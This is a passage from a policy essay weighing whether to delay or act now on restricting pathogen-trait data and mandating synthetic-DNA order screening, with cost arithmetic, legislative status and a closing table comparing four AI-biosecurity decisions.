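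The most serious objection is that data access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal, considers how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The WHO estimates that excess deaths averaged about 20,000 a day in 2020 and 2021, so even a short delay to a vaccine could have caused great harm.

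Bloomfield and colleagues worry most about data that link genetics to traits, and less about a genome alone. But doctors and vaccine developers soon needed such data to learn which mutations helped the virus spread or escape antibodies. Any restriction therefore needs an exception that opens the relevant data automatically when an outbreak begins, because a committee that has to approve each request would be too slow.

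In ordinary times the loss depends on how long vetting takes. If a data set is useful for ten years, a three-week check takes up 0.6 per cent of that time. A nine-month wait, like the longest that Hensley's colleagues faced after the anthrax attacks, takes up 7.5 per cent. Some of the loss could be permanent, because scientists might delete data, or never collect them, if storing them became too much trouble. Curators reportedly destroyed their collections in a similar way under the select-agent rules.

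The main thing to learn is which data give a model dangerous abilities. Researchers can test this in a secure setting by training otherwise identical models with and without a data set and comparing them. Such experiments could produce useful answers within months, without anyone having to publish the data first. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to regularly reassess and refine the restrictions, as the theory recommends.

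The option is less durable if other laboratories can repeat the measurements. Once a foreign group publishes equivalent results, the restriction protects little but still inconveniences scientists. It is most valuable for expensive experiments that few groups can perform.

On balance, funders should withhold new data of this kind for the small number of viruses that could cause a pandemic, grant access after vetting that takes weeks, and release the data automatically in an outbreak. If experiments showed that models trained without these data predict the same traits almost as well, funders should publish the data, because the restriction would slow science without reducing the danger.

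### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA made to a sequence they specify. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening matters for AI because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes the pathogen. Kaelber argues that AI tools will not let people manufacture viruses without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

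American rules are incomplete. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Companies that sell to private customers have no general legal duty to screen.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would create one. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that it would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that suppliers would undergo audits and civil penalties could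 reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. In October Panjabi wrote that the bill had not moved since January.

The European Union has also relied on voluntary screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with controls on the sale of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to the proposal, and companies would then need time to comply.

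Delivering dangerous DNA to someone who intends to use it is the irreversible step here, because the supplier cannot make the customer return it. Congress, by contrast, could repeal a screening law, and suppliers could stop screening the next day. They would not recover the money they had spent on software and audits, but for many that would be a small sum. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading American firms already apply its standards.

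A law would still improve protection, because voluntary screening leaves gaps. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen, and each of the eight catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. Screening then has a 72 per cent chance of catching an order if the attacker chooses a supplier at random, but no chance if the attacker finds one that does not screen. If all ten screened, the chance would be 90 per cent in both cases. The law would impose most of its new costs on two firms and make the other eight firms' screening much more effective.

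Whether to wait depends mainly on the sunk cost. In the managed-access example, the expected loss was 5 a year. Suppose universal screening prevents a tenth of that loss, a benefit of 0.5 a year. If the system costs 0.3 to set up and 0.1 a year to run, the law produces a net benefit of 0.1 in its first year, even if Congress then repeals it and recovers none of the setup cost. Waiting for information cannot be better, because a government that acts now can use the same information next year. If the system cost 1 to set up, the first year's benefit would not cover the costs, and the government would have to compare the two plans in full.

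Screening would also provide information that waiting would not. Suppliers that keep proper records can show how often people try to buy dangerous sequences. This resembles Gans's learning from use, except that people would be adopting a reversible precaution rather than the dangerous technology.

Supporters of waiting have little reason to object to gene synthesis screening, which is compatible with delaying AI rules. The American Enterprise Institute published both Rinehart's case for delay and Franz's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026), which finds support for screening in both parties and in industry. ITIF also preferred general biosecurity rules to restrictions on open models.

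Despite this agreement, Congress has not passed a law. Since January, suppliers have kept delivering orders that nobody was required to check, and nobody has had to defend the absence of a rule. Congress loses a sunk benefit by waiting, because no later law can recall DNA that a supplier has already sold.

The rule would need regular updates. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers have warned that AI models can produce sequences that screening software fails to recognise. A fixed list in a statute would go out of date, as SB 1047's spending threshold did. The Senate bill would create a federal list of concerning sequences and a controlled setting for testing new rules and standards, which should make revision easier.

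Of the four decisions, requiring DNA screening now would limit later choices the least. If screening proved unnecessary but became entrenched, it would mostly waste a modest amount of money and time, whereas entrenched filters on hosted chatbots could block useful research for years. That difference matters more than the fact that a company can remove filters faster than Congress can repeal a law. Congress should therefore pass a screening law without waiting for another trial of AI uplift. This judgement would change if investigators found that attackers could easily get the same DNA from foreign suppliers or make it on their own machines, because screening would then prevent very little.

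### The four decisions compared

"Delay" in this table means postponing publication for weights and data, and postponing the precaution for chatbots and DNA.

| | Open weights | Chatbot safeguards | Pathogen data | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody can undo | Publication | Dangerous answers already given; theft of the weights | Publication | Delivery of dangerous DNA |
| What delay costs | Benefits to users and independent researchers | Harm before the safeguards start | Slower science, and possibly late vaccines in an outbreak | Protection in the meantime |
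| What people will learn, and when | The model's abilities, within weeks or months | Misuse patterns and blocked work, continuously | Which data matter, within months | How often people place suspicious orders, once screening starts |
| Will the option last? | Only until an equivalent model is public | Yes, while the weights stay private and the company keeps its commitments | Until another group publishes equivalent data | Yes for the law, but not for orders already delivered |
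| Judgement | Test first if the model surpasses open ones in biology | Act before the danger is certain | Restrict a few new data sets, with an outbreak exception | Act now |
| Fact that would change it | A runway of only a few weeks | Filters that block much ordinary research | Models that do as well without the data | Easy access to DNA without screened suppliers |
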